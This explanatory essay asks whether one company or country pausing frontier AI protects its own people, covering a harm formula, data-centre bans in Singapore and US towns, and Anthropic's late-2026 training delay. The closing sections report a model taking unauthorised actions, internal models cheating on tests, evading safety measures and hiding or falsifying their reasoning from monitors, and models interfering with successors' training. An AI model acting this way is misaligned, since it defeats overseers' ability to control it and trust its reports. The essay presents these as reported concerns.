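# Whether pausing frontier AI alone protects the company or country that pauses

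## What pausing alone means and how AI harm reaches a population

In a unilateral pause in artificial intelligence (AI), one company or country halts or delays building more capable AI, whatever others do. A conditional pause also begins with one party alone, but that party resumes if the others do not follow. Both concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, which a few companies train in large data centres. Much of the public argument is about stopping everywhere at once. A narrower question is whether one company or country that stops while the rest carry on reduces the harm its own people suffer from AI.

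It is unclear whether pausing alone protects a company or country, because AI is partly a local industry and partly software that anyone with a connection can reach. A town without a data centre avoids the noise of one but still receives fraudulent phone calls in cloned voices. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) opens with the declaration governments made at Bletchley Park in 2023 that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, concedes in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that a national pause might fail, since a country that stops gives up large benefits while the risks stay global. It calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by carrying on but all of them end up worse off. It proposes solving this with a treaty, which a country pausing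 alone would not have.

Companies are nonetheless weighing what they can do alone. In December 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #197* on a second essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, about pacing the frontier, including steps Anthropic had taken on its own.

### Four acts that share a name

Training is the computation that turns data into a working model. Strictly speaking, a developer pauses only when it stops training. Its existing models keep running, but it creates no stronger ones.

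Withholding a finished model is different from not building one, because thieves can still copy the model, staff can use it, and the company can use it to help develop its successor. Loss of control, meaning an AI system acting against its developer's intentions in ways the developer fails to stop, can begin during an internal test. Withholding the model spares the public the harm that comes from ordinary release, but also denies them the benefits.

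A local ban on using an AI product stops law-abiding residents from using it, but does not stop the company from developing it. If the ban is on data centres instead, the company can train its model in the next county or on another continent, and residents can keep using the same apps.

Evidence about one of these acts is poor evidence about the others. A council that blocks a data centre may learn about the effects on noise and water, but it learns nothing new about fraud. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous but disagreed about what "pause" meant, with proposals ranging from a six-month break to a total stop. They roughly agreed that a successful pause would require governments to ban frontier models at home, track advanced chips, and refuse to sell those chips to countries that don't take part. A single country can impose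 the ban, but it can restrict chip sales only if it has some control over the supply, and a company can do neither.

### Whose harm counts

"Own population" means a country's residents or, for a company, its users, its staff and the residents of its home country. A company's groups can fare differently, since an American company's users may live mostly abroad, far from its data centres and outside the protection of American police. It makes sense to count everyone who was a user on the day the pause began, because otherwise a company's record could improve just because customers left for a rival with a worse product.

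Countries and companies also have different tools when they pause. A country can tax, ban and inspect, but a company controls little beyond its own models, so it cannot stop its former users from switching to a competitor.

### How the harm arrives

Some harm comes from building AI at home. Data centres make noise, use water and compete for electricity. These harms mostly affect people in the same area. Machines that serve existing models to the public are as loud as machines that train new ones, so a pause helps those people only if the pauser builds fewer data centres or switches some off.

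AI products used within a country can also harm people there, as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or a screening program wrongly rejects job applicants. It makes little difference to the person harmed whether the developer is domestic or foreign. When a domestic company holds back its next model, customers can keep the old one or buy a foreign one, and how much the pause helps depends on which they do.

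AI can also harm people who never chose to use it. A criminal group can use a capable model from anywhere to attack a hospital in a country that has never trained one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that preventing AI-enabled cyberattacks requires international cooperation on norms and enforcement. Open weights, which are a model's trained parameters published for anyone to download, run and alter, make such attacks harder to prevent because nobody can recall them after release.

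AI can harm a population through trade, without any crime or malfunction. If foreign firms use AI to do translation or bookkeeping at a tenth of the price, domestic translators and bookkeepers lose work whether or not their country builds models. A pause may speed up these losses if domestic firms lose access to tools that their competitors keep.

The last kind of harm is a worldwide catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or AI systems that humans can no longer control. Borders offer little protection against either, so people in a country that paused would be exposed along with everyone else. That is less controversial than how soon such a catastrophe might happen, which is sharply disputed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance that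 within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The magazine called his timing an outlier and reported that most people in the same circle think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

Spillover is harm that reaches a population from AI built elsewhere. Everything on this list except the neighbours' complaints can arrive this way, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accordingly concludes for policy that some hazards are difficult for a single actor to manage. That doesn't make pausing alone hopeless, and how much it can achieve depends on a few quantities that we can at least write down.

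### Counting the harm avoided

For the pauser's own population, over the length of the pause:

Harm avoided = L + S(1 − r) − B

L is the place-bound harm that the pause prevents. S is the harm that the unbuilt model would have done at home by every other route, and r, for replacement, is the share of S that other developers' models cause instead. B is the harm from lost defences or lost bargaining power. For example, criminals might find software flaws that the stronger model would have found first, or a country might miss out on concessions it could have won because others needed its AI.

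The sum leaves out harm from models that already exist, because a pause in building new ones does not switch them off. It also leaves out harm that would have happened anyway, because r covers only harm that replaces what the missing model would have caused. For example, if a foreign chatbot would have misled the same people with or without the pause, the pause has no effect on that harm.

The value of r depends mainly on the lag, the time a follower needs to match what the leader could already do. Suppose the world's leading developer pauses for 12 months, and let L = 5, S = 30 and B = 6, where all numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary. Suppose also that the harm is spread evenly over the year, and that r rises steadily from 0 on the first day to 1 when the follower catches up, then stays there. With a lag of three months, r averages 0.5 over the first three months and 1 over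 the other nine, so its average for the year is 0.875.

| Lag | Average r | S(1 − r) | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.875 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| 6 months | 0.75 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 15 | 14 |
| None: the pauser is already behind the frontier | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The same pause is worth five times as much with a one-year lead as with a three-month lead. For a country already behind the frontier, equally harmful models are on sale from the first day, so S drops out and the result is L − B, here a small loss. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a country with second-rate models has fewer defences and less bargaining power to lose, so its B should be lower than the leader's. With B = 2, it would gain 3 units, all from avoiding place-bound harm.

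These calculations depend heavily on place-bound harm. That harm should be excluded for users who live far from any data centre, and the leader's pause then does them net harm whenever the lag is shorter than 4.8 months.

The calculation also assumes that r rises evenly, which is a bad assumption for some harms. Fraud gets a little worse with each better model, but a capability such as designing a pathogen may be absent below some level of skill and present above it. In that case r stays at 0 until the follower reaches that level, then jumps to 1. With the same invented numbers, a six-month lag would then avoid 14 units instead of 6.5. A version of this reasoning underlies what Astral Codex Ten calls the surgical pause, in which a leader who is two years ahead and close to building something dangerous stops for slightly less than two years and spends the time on safety research. Astral Codex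 Ten says that a single leading laboratory could in theory do this without anyone else's agreement, but that the leader may not know how close the danger is or how long its lead is.

Any benefit from safety research done during a pause comes after the developer resumes, if it then releases a less harmful model than it otherwise would have. The formula omits this benefit, as well as the risk that a developer that has fallen behind will rush when it resumes.

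The value of r can exceed 1. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued that a pause would push research towards countries and laboratories less concerned with safety, and that the least careful researchers would leave first, some of them by working remotely. PauseAI accepts a version of this argument for pauses of fixed length, because several of today's leading companies grew out of worry about AI risk and a pause could let less careful ones catch up. If the replacement does a fifth more harm than the original would have, r is 1.2, and a country with L = 5, S = 30 and B = 6 ends up 7 units worse off by pausing.

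A less discussed argument points in the other direction. Followers copy the leader's published ideas, and some practise distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the leader builds nothing new, followers have nothing new to copy from it, so pausing may lengthen the lag on which the pause's benefit depends. Whether this outweighs Belrose's effect is an empirical question, and the participants in 2023 had little evidence beyond analogies with nuclear weapons and ozone treaties.

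### Everyone's total, the weakest link and the single best effort

A public good, such as clean air, benefits everyone once it exists, and one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers whether this economic framework fits advanced AI, using climate change, nuclear safety and global health as comparisons. The framework is relevant to a company or country that pauses alone because it distinguishes between ways that separate efforts combine. The amount everyone enjoys may be the sum of all contributions, the smallest of them, or the largest.

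Barrett's *Why cooperate?* applied this to relations between states, and Anomaly's (2009) review of the book gives these examples. Slowing climate change depends on total effort, so most countries matter somewhat, but Monaco hardly matters. Eradicating polio depends on the weakest link, because a single country where the virus circulates can undo the work of the others. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort, so one country with a good enough missile can save everyone.

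AI harms fall under all three rules. Greenhouse gases from data centres add up across the world, so a country that runs a tenth of the world's computing can remove at most a tenth of those emissions by pausing alone, and less if data centre construction moves abroad. Its residents get only a small share of the benefit.

Help with building biological weapons is closer to the weakest-link case. If nine capable models refuse to help an attacker, a tenth that complies is enough, so everyone's protection is about as good as the worst safeguards on any model able to help. A pause can raise that minimum substantially if the least careful developer pauses, though only to the level of the next least careful, and a careful developer's pause doesn't raise it at all. This is a problem for voluntary pauses because, as Astral Codex Ten observes, the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely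 to take part.

Protection against flaws in widely used software depends on the single best effort. Whoever has the strongest model can find a flaw first, and once the vendor ships the repair, every user has it. If the leader pauses, the runner-up becomes the world's best defender. The resulting loss of protection, recorded in B, falls on the pauser's own people as well as everyone else.

Loss of control does not fit neatly under any of the three. If five developers each had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year (these numbers are also invented), the chance that at least one would do so would be 9.6 per cent. If the leader paused and the others changed nothing, that chance would fall to 7.8 per cent, making the pauser's population and everyone else safer. But if the other four hurried to take the lead and the risk from each rose to 2.5 per cent, the total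 would return to 9.6 per cent. They might instead relax once the leader was out of the race, and then the gain would grow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a reason they might hurry, which is that institutions may favour stronger safeguards and still worry about losing ground to others that move faster.

The three rules also bear on whether anyone will follow a pauser's example. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play contribution games one after another under each rule. Theory predicted the least free riding when the outcome depends on the weakest link, because nobody can rely on someone else's effort, and the most when it depends on the single best effort. The results strongly confirmed both predictions. A laboratory game is far removed from AI, but the findings are mildly encouraging about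 shared safeguards and discouraging about defence, where each country has a reason to wait for another to do the expensive work.

Barrett gives a separate chapter to mutual restraint, "agreeing what states ought not to do", and a pause fits better there than among goods that somebody supplies. The Montreal Protocol on gases that destroy the ozone layer imposed trade sanctions on holdouts once enough countries had signed, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate bound only 38 wealthy countries and let more than 150 others benefit without limiting their own emissions. Barrett attributes Montreal's success to its design. Anomaly thinks this explanation is incomplete, because the ozone-destroying gases had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. Frontier AI looks more like fossil fuels in this respect, which makes it harder for others to join a pause without giving up much.

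### Expressing a lag in hours of work

Expressing a lag in months requires some measure of what a model can do. One option is the time horizon, devised at METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined it as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to models. A model with a ten-hour horizon therefore has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person ten hours, however long the model itself takes.

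In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a follower with half the leader's horizon is 3.6 months behind, and one with a quarter of it is 7.2 months behind. The lag in months is 3.6 × log₂(leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon). If the leader's horizon is 27 hours, the lags of 3, 6 and 12 months in the invented example correspond to follower horizons of about 15, 8.5 and 2.7 hours. If a developer at the frontier stands still for 12 months while others keep to the trend, frontier models will be able to handle tasks roughly ten times as long as its own models can.

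METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, so a six-month lag might really be five and a half months. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but this matters less when comparing two models, because an error that inflates both horizons equally doesn't change their ratio. There was not enough data to test whether METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

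A more serious objection is that real work is messier than test tasks. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, models inside Google and OpenAI succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about nine and 16 minutes respectively, while estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work in October, up from 23 per cent in March. That is fast progress, but it is far from even odds on a 27-hour job. If practical ability grows more slowly than the benchmark, a year's pause gives up less than a factor of ten in usable skill, and a follower a few months behind is closer to the leader in what it lets a fraudster or a hacker do. This smaller gap raises r early in a pause, before the follower has formally caught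 up. A single lag taken from software tasks may also be wrong for biology or persuasion, where a follower could be level with the leader or years behind it.

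## Data-centre bans in Singapore and in US towns

Abstaining alone should work best against local harm (L in the formula for harm avoided), such as the noise of a data centre, because this harm doesn't depend on how far behind a rival is. Singapore tried this when it halted new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and dozens of American communities voted on similar measures on 3 November 2026. Neither was a pause in developing AI. Singapore acted before the chatbot boom, when companies were moving their email and files to the cloud, and the American measures mostly regulate land.

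### Singapore's halt and the move to Johor

Singapore's government told the industry about the pause in 2019. The Ministry of Trade and Industry set out the terms in a parliamentary answer, *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). The government stopped releasing state land for data centres and stopped their development on existing state land. The ministry was worried about how fast the sector was growing, given how much water and electricity it used. In five years the government had approved 14 centres whose computers could draw a combined 768 megawatts (MW) of power, up from 307 MW in the five years before.

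By 2021 Singapore had more than 70 data centres in operation, with a combined capacity of about 1,000 MW, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022). They used 7 per cent of the country's electricity, Lim reports in *Thirsty, Tired, Wired*. The government began taking applications again on 20 July 2022, according to *Launch of pilot Data Centre Call for Application* (2022) from IMDA, the media and telecoms regulator, but in practice it kept new capacity tightly restricted for several more years. The Economic Development Board (EDB, 2023) announced about 80 MW for four operators. A second round, with at least 200 MW on offer, did not open until December 2025, according to EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025).

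If Singapore had kept approving data centres at the earlier rate of about 154 MW a year, it would have added roughly 460 MW over the three years of the pause, equal to about 3 per cent of the country's electricity use in 2021. This estimate is probably too low, because demand for computing rose steeply afterwards. Existing centres kept running, so the pause prevented an increase in load but did not reduce the existing load.

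Much of the building moved across the strait to the Malaysian state of Johor. Johor had 10 MW of data-centre capacity in operation in 2021 and over 900 MW at the end of 2025, according to figures Lim obtained from the market research firm DC Byte. By August 2026 it had 1,110 MW to Singapore's 1,118 MW, according to figures from the property consultancy Knight Frank in TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026). Much more is planned, but some of it may not be built. In mid-2025, DC Byte's *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025) classed 60 per cent of Johor's planned 5.7 GW as early-stage.

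Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) calls Johor the "overwhelming, $35 billion beneficiary" of Singapore's moratorium. Some data centres would have gone there without the moratorium. Lim notes that electricity in Johor costs roughly half as much as in Singapore, that the state exempted operators from property and income tax, and that Chinese companies had been looking for sites abroad since the trade war of 2018. Singapore also encouraged the move. Its development board promoted Johor and the nearby Indonesian island of Batam as complements to Singapore, and Keppel, a company with government links, built Johor's first large modern centre.

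### Power and water in Johor

Data centres across Malaysia drew 710 MW in 2025, up from 405 MW in 2024, according to CNA's *Peninsular Malaysia power use seen up 4.9% in 2027* (2026). They averaged 7 per cent of the country's power consumption in 2026, about the same share as Singapore's data centres in 2021. The share reached a record 9.3 per cent during a hot week in August, when cooling took more energy, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026). Officials expected no new gas-fired plant before the end of 2027.

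Malaysia's government plans a separate wholesale market for large electricity users to safeguard supply for households and factories, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*. *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026) reports that the government is also considering a tariff under which heavy users pay more of the cost. Both measures are precautions and do not show that data centres have already raised Malaysian household bills.

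Official figures for data centres' water use in Johor are smaller than the public argument might suggest. A state minister told the assembly in November 2026 that Johor's 19 operating centres had asked for 73 million litres a day and the state had approved 21 million, about 1 per cent of its treated water. The minister blamed falling reservoirs on drought and said that the six affected dams supply no data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor's treated water output*. The figures come from a government that wants the investment, but they are specific enough for opponents to check. The share could grow quickly. Khaleej Times cites an estimate that planned projects would multiply Johor's data-centre capacity eightfold. If water use rose proportionally, data centres would take more than 8 per cent of today's treated supply.

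Johor seems to take that prospect seriously. In November 2025 the state stopped approving the two lowest tiers of data centre, which tend to have older cooling systems and might each use up to 50 million litres of water a day, according to The Business Times' *South-east Asia seeks data centre investments*. South China Morning Post's *Data centres in Malaysia’s Johor told to wait for water ‘until mid-2027’* (2025) reports that the state also told operators to delay until mid-2027 any expansion that needs water for cooling.

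People living beside the construction sites have fared worse than the state averages imply, and have faced the kind of harm that Singaporeans escaped. In February 2026 about 50 people protested at a site in Gelang Patah, less than a kilometre from the nearest homes. Lim writes that they represented 1,000 residents, who described the dust in the air as dangerous. The land developer set up two free car washes. Some residents had also noticed a drop in water pressure, though the operator, ZDATA, denied causing it and the centre was not yet running.

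Singapore did not escape all the effects of Johor's data centres, because both depend on the Johor River for water. All 19 of Johor's centres get their water from plants on the river, and a 1962 agreement entitles Singapore to draw up to 250 million gallons a day from it, according to Singapore's Ministry of Sustainability and the Environment. The centres' approved supply is about 2 per cent of that entitlement, so the effect on Singapore is slight so far. But when pollution from a source other than the data centres got into the river, it closed several treatment plants, including one that Singapore's water agency operates, EdgeProp reports.

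### The American votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Fewer than half of the measures were bans. Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (2026) counts five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 41 were advisory votes with no legal force. The rest covered issues such as zoning, tax incentives and whether large projects need voters' approval.

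Ohio had 21 of the measures. Several of its towns, including Sunbury and Defiance, banned centres that use more than 25 MW, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), whose headline overstates the result. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) advises developers that in many cases state law protects projects that already hold approvals. As in Singapore, the votes therefore mainly affect future projects. Ohio already has more than 200 data centres in operation.

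Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, found that opponents' main concerns were utility bills, water depletion and air pollution. Trapnell adds the land that centres occupy and the noise of cooling systems and generators. An Ohio organiser quoted in CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026) said that residents feared for their children's health, including asthma, even where a developer would generate its own power. It is too early to measure whether the votes have reduced any of these harms, but where a centre is built largely determines who bears them.

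| Harm | Who shares it | Effect of one town's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, construction dust, a lost view | People close to the site | Removes it, unless the centre goes up just past the town line |
| Exhaust from generators on the site | The town and places downwind | Removes most of it |
| Water use | Everyone on the same river or aquifer | Helps only if the centre moves to other water |
| Electricity prices | Customers across the regional grid | Close to none |
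| Greenhouse gases | The world | Close to none |

### Why a town's ban barely changes its bills

A single town has the least control over the complaint that organisers heard most often. Ohio belongs to PJM, a grid that covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., and serves roughly 67 million people. Generators sell power in markets that PJM runs for the whole region, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. A large new data centre anywhere on the grid adds to demand in those markets.

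In an invented example, a town of 6,700 people bans a data centre that would add $100 million a year to the bills of PJM's customers, spread evenly per person. If the developer builds in the next county, the grid carries the same load and the town's bills don't change. If the developer leaves the region, the town saves $10,000 a year, or about $1.50 a resident, and the other $99.99 million in savings goes to everyone else on the grid. The saving would become noticeable only if most of the region joined the ban. By contrast, the town gets the whole benefit of keeping out the centre's noise.

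The example leaves out some local costs. A congested line can raise prices in one part of a grid, and a utility may charge its own customers for a new substation. Even then, the customers who pay are usually spread across a utility's territory, which is much larger than a town.

It is harder to say how much data centres have raised bills so far. Household electricity prices have risen more than 10 per cent across the United States since 2024 and more than 20 per cent in Ohio, according to Reuters figures in Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are on the ballot in 10 states tomorrow* (2026). Fuel costs and ageing equipment also pushed prices up, so comparing Ohio with the national average doesn't show how much of the difference is due to its data centres. The pressure from demand will probably grow. The same article cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centres could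 use 11.8 per cent of US electricity by 2030, with a range from 9.5 to 15.3 per cent.

### What residents gave up

Harwood, North Dakota, the one place where the industry's side won, shows what a town could lose by refusing. The town has fewer than 1,000 people, and the company Applied Digital is building a $3 billion data centre there. The measure on the ballot would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large future projects, but it would not have banned them or affected the centre already under construction, according to Digi24's Romanian report, *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*. Residents rejected it by 325 votes to 105. The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour* reports that one councilman feared Applied Digital would try to detach its site from the town if the measure passed, taking the tax revenue with it.

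Harwood expects about $1.65 million a year in property tax from the data centre, six times what it collected in total in 2024, according to the Italian outlet Blueconomy's *Harwood, l’unica città americana che ha detto sì ai data center*. This is around $1,800 a resident. The mayor reasoned that if Harwood had turned the centre down, it would have gone to neighbouring Fargo and Harwood would have received no tax from it. One resident supported the project after the local electricity cooperative told him that it would not raise bills.

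Jobs are a much smaller part of the loss. Applied Digital expects to employ about 200 people, or one for every $15 million invested. Malaysia's government expects 27 approved projects to create 4,053 jobs, or one for nearly every 56 million ringgit (about $14 million) invested. A town that refuses a data centre therefore loses mainly tax revenue, and a place that waives the tax to attract one, as Johor did for its early operators, forgoes most of the benefit. An official in Selangor, Malaysia's richest state, told Reuters that such projects had historically done little for the local economy.

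Residents who refuse a data centre can still use AI. None of the American measures restricts chatbot use, and Singapore's companies can run most of their work from Johor without a delay that customers would notice, since delays begin at a distance of 50 to 100 kilometres, according to Lim.

### Whether the bans only move the harm

Critics of local bans reply that the bans make nobody better off overall. *Data Centers and the Right to Water in Johor* argues that when Singapore restricted data-centre growth to protect its own resources, it shifted the environmental cost to neighbouring Malaysia. This is largely right for the region as a whole, and the total environmental cost may even have risen. Singapore generates nearly all its electricity from natural gas, while Malaysia still burns coal and does not plan to close its last coal plant until 2044, so the same computing probably releases more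 carbon dioxide there.

The critics' point doesn't show that Singapore failed to protect its own people. Singaporeans kept the land and electricity that several hundred more megawatts of data centres would have used, and the dust fell on Gelang Patah, in Johor. This may have been unfair to Johor, but the ban did what Singapore's government wanted. Their point is stronger for a small American town, because the developer's second choice may be a short drive away. If Harwood's data centre had gone to Fargo, about ten kilometres away, Harwood would have avoided the noise but not any effect on regional power prices.

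Moving the harm also becomes harder as more places refuse data centres. Johor now rejects the designs that use the most water, and a property analyst told Reuters that investors were already asking about Thailand. If enough communities refused data centres, their bans would start to limit how much computing capacity anyone could build. The property firm JLL already lists residents' objections, along with grid connections and equipment, among the causes of delays of three months or more, which affected 57 per cent of projects worldwide in 2025. But US capacity under construction still grew 48 per cent between December 2025 and June 2026, according to CNA. An analyst there expected developers shut out of Ohio towns to build elsewhere.

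## Anthropic's delay of its next model in November 2026

None of those bans stopped anyone from training a model. In the same month, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed training its own next model. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a sequel to a September essay that called for slower AI development. He announced that Anthropic had moved the model's pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, from November to January.

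### What stopped and what carried on

The delay will last at least six weeks, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if its safety and security work was not good enough by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one. The release pause will last until Anthropic gets better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

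For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its researchers also may not use that model to make future models more capable.

| Measure | What it held back | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The next model's main training run, until January at the earliest | Smaller-scale research |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models |
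| 14-day rule | A new model's help with building later ones | Its help with safety work, and older models' help with everything |

Amodei expects the smaller-scale research to recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it, according to the Russian report *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* in Profile. Customers had also just received new products, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*.

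Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the delay. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had earlier stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

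The delay announced in November had begun by 26 October, when Anthropic told investors about it in the filing for its stock market listing. Tech Trenches quotes the filing as saying that the company had "recently" put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, to protect its weights from theft.

### How the 14-day rule works

AI already does much of the work of building AI. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker. If each model speeds up work on the next, progress could accelerate until people can no longer follow it, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei says it is dangerous for any company to attempt the full version, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. He thinks today's models can't do this, but that models may soon be able to.

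At today's pace, the rule slows development only slightly. If a company trained a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would add at most 8 per cent to each cycle, and probably much less, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. If AI shortened the cycle to two weeks, the same wait could double it. The rule therefore matters most if progress becomes very fast. Amodei compares such a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

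He wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, which could lengthen a six-month cycle by up to a third or a half. Anthropic's own rule sets a much shorter wait, though he said the company may extend it.

### What the delay could do for users, staff and Americans

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The delay gives Anthropic time to strengthen its defences before it creates more valuable weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. The company is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which should give intruders fewer ways in.

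How much this protects Americans depends on what a thief could get elsewhere. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a Chinese group that stole the newest Claude could immediately gain as much as a year of progress. Subscribing to a Google model would not provide this, because Google sells access but keeps the weights. The group might try to steal Google's weights instead, so replacement (the share of the avoided harm that other developers' models cause anyway) is above zero, but probably lower than for ordinary misuse such as fraud.

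Users stand to gain from the repairs. Amodei said that the delay had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is hard to tell from the count how many would have let an intruder reach the weights or customers' data, and Anthropic would probably have fixed some without any delay. Amodei called the number typical of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. If so, a customer who leaves Anthropic may move to a company with a similar number of issues, some still unfixed.

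The delay's most useful effect may be that employees who would have been launching a large training run have time for other work. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run models, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Mathur also reports that the company is improving its training data and is checking that major new algorithms are safe, and that people can monitor the resulting models, before it uses those algorithms in training. These improvements could make the next model less harmful.

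Anthropic's staff also face the risks of a new model before anyone else. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, describes AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend and have access to sensitive assets. In the near term, Anthropic expects this danger mainly inside large AI companies, where such a system could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety. Delaying the training run delays this risk at Anthropic until more people are watching for it. Other developers' models would replace almost none of this harm as long as it stays inside the company, because a misbehaving Google model would be running in Google's systems. If the harm spread beyond the company, everyone would be exposed, whichever developer's model caused it.

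### The models Anthropic already has

Delaying the next model does not remove the danger from models that are finished but unreleased. On 24 November, six days before Amodei's essay, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources. The article reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

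The sources gave two technical reasons. First, companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating on those tests, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Second, researchers used to monitor models by having them write out their reasoning, but the most advanced internal models now sometimes hide their reasoning or show researchers a misleading version.

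The account relies on anonymous sources, not a survey, so it is unclear what share of employees "many" means. Some sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. At least part of the story is easy to confirm, because the unreleased models have produced public results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years.

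If the worried employees are right, the release pause protects users and the public from ordinary misuse of these models, but staff still work alongside them. Anthropic seems to accept this. Its spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Delaying pretraining fits that view better than withholding a finished model does, but it only helps with the next model. Protection from the current models has to come from the monitoring and security work.

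Some people at both companies are discussing whether to keep all future frontier models internal. That would prevent some misuse by the public, but it would also deny outside defenders the best tools while the developers' own research kept speeding up.

### Six weeks in hours of work

METR estimates that the time horizon of frontier models, meaning the length of task they have even odds of completing, doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by about 30 per cent during a six-week delay (2^0.38 ≈ 1.3). If the horizon is 27 hours today, it will be about 35 hours six weeks from now. A 12-week delay would raise the growth to about 70 per cent, and if Anthropic's smaller-scale research won back two of the six weeks, it would fall to about 20 per cent.

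However, this conversion treats progress as smooth, while a single company's progress comes in steps. The delay makes no difference to what Anthropic can offer until the next model would have been ready. For the six weeks after that, Anthropic lacks a whole generation of improvement, which might mean a factor of two or more. The gap closes when the model arrives, if its successors are not also late. The factor of 1.3 is roughly the average gap if every later model is also six weeks late.

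The trend also comes from public models and mostly software tasks, so the factor of 1.3 may be wrong for fraud or biology. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR has estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI is helping. If Anthropic's internal progress is faster than the public trend, Anthropic gives up more than a factor of 1.3 by waiting.

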